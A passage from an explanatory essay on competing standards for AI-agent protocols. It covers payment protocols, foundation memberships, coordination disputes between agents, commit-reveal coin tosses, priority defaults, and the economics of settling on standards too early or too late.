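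Membership lists are poor evidence that rivals have agreed on a protocol. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe have all joined the x402 Foundation, as Dautner (2026) reports in *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*, yet Stripe also backs the competing MPP. The three card companies are competing to build their own payment services for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* (2026). Joining requires little and protects a company whichever protocol wins. Saloner mentions a more cynical reading of the Unix contest, that companies with their own systems to protect joined the open effort to slow it down.

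The rivals may also coexist. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and warns merchants not to wait for a winner. Farrell and Simcoe point out that most shops already accept several kinds of payment card, so customers can choose one without much risk. Similarly, software can support two protocols or translate between them. This works only if the protocols' owners allow it. When Atari built a converter so that its users could play Nintendo games, Nintendo used its intellectual property rights to block it.

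Developers are still looking for wider agreement on common protocols. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that rival AI companies were working together on protocols that would let their agents communicate.

### What a shared message format leaves open

Suppose two delivery companies' agents both want a warehouse's only loading bay at nine o'clock, and each would rather come at ten than collide. A shared protocol lets them identify themselves and understand each other's requests perfectly, but they may still both insist on nine. As the earlier calculations showed, talking doesn't guarantee agreement when each side prefers a different outcome.

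Supporting several standards lets an agent read more message formats, but it doesn't settle which of two agents gets a nine o'clock slot they both want. If both agents accept two priority rules that favour different agents, they still have to choose between the rules.

A protocol could settle such disputes if it also included:

- **A common random signal.** Neither agent should control the coin. Each could pick a secret number and send a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which commits the agent to the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers, and one agent gets its choice if the sum is even and the other if it is odd. The agent that reveals last already knows the result, so the protocol must count a refusal to reveal as a loss.
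- **A default order of priority.** The lower identification number could decide, as in the rule described earlier, but companies would then compete for low numbers. Giving priority to whoever asks first would favour companies with faster connections.
- **A way to declare acceptable rules.** An agent card could list the fairness rules that an agent accepts, and two agents could use one that appears on both lists.
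- **Recourse after a breach.** An agent that gives way today in return for priority tomorrow needs a signed record of the promise and someone with the power to enforce it.

These additions affect one another. In the asymmetric game, two agents with no rule in common got nothing. A protocol could prevent this by tossing a fair coin between the two concerts whenever the lists don't overlap. Each principal would then do best by listing only the rule that favours its own side, whatever the other listed. The coin would decide every dispute, so the declarations would be pointless, but listing only one rule would no longer leave both agents with nothing.

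Existing payment protocols provide some of what agents need for recourse. AP2 uses signatures to prove that someone gave an agent permission to pay, which would help in a dispute over whether a purchase was authorised. It would not by itself compensate an agent whose partner broke a promise to take turns. 황 notes that payment standards don't supply controls such as spending limits, emergency stops and audit logs, so whoever runs the agent has to add them.

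### Settling too early or too late

Companies that agree quickly may end up with an inferior standard. Suppose everyone uses design A, which is worth 3 to each company when its partner uses it too. A better design, B, would be worth 4, and mismatched designs are worth nothing. Everyone would gain if all switched to B together, but no company gains by switching first. A company that can use only one design should switch once more than 43% of the others have done so, or more than 50% if switching costs 0.5.

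Economists disagree about how often this happens. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which some believe survived only because it was established early. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence and argued that markets usually move to a better technology when the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Farrell and Simcoe note that both views are hard to test, because an ideal experiment would give a randomly chosen design an early lead.

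Shared governance can make a poor early choice easier to correct. In July 2026, MCP changed how agents find and connect to servers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls this a break with the previous standard. When a foundation publishes one new version, companies don't have to guess which replacement the others will choose. They can also support both versions during the change. But each revision creates work for them, and the companies that have built most on the old version have the most reason to resist.

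Waiting also has drawbacks. Buyers who fear choosing the losing design may put off buying anything. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a large standards body, reported in 1991 that developing a standard took 87 months on average. At that pace, work begun when Anthropic introduced MCP would not finish before 2031. Meanwhile, companies build products and win customers, which raises the extra benefit D and makes them less willing to give way. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that decisions at the internet's main engineering body slowed as the internet became commercial.

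Farrell and Simcoe describe partial standards as a way to speed up agreement. Companies standardise what they can agree on and leave the rest open. For agents, that could mean reserving a field in each message for a priority rule and agreeing on a default. Companies could add other rules later.

Choosing the default early helps because companies can agree more easily before they know which side of a dispute their agents will be on. Card networks, shops and AI developers already know which side of a purchase they will be on, so they may find it harder to agree on payment rules than on a rule for disputes such as the one over the loading bay, where any company's agent could be the one asked to wait.
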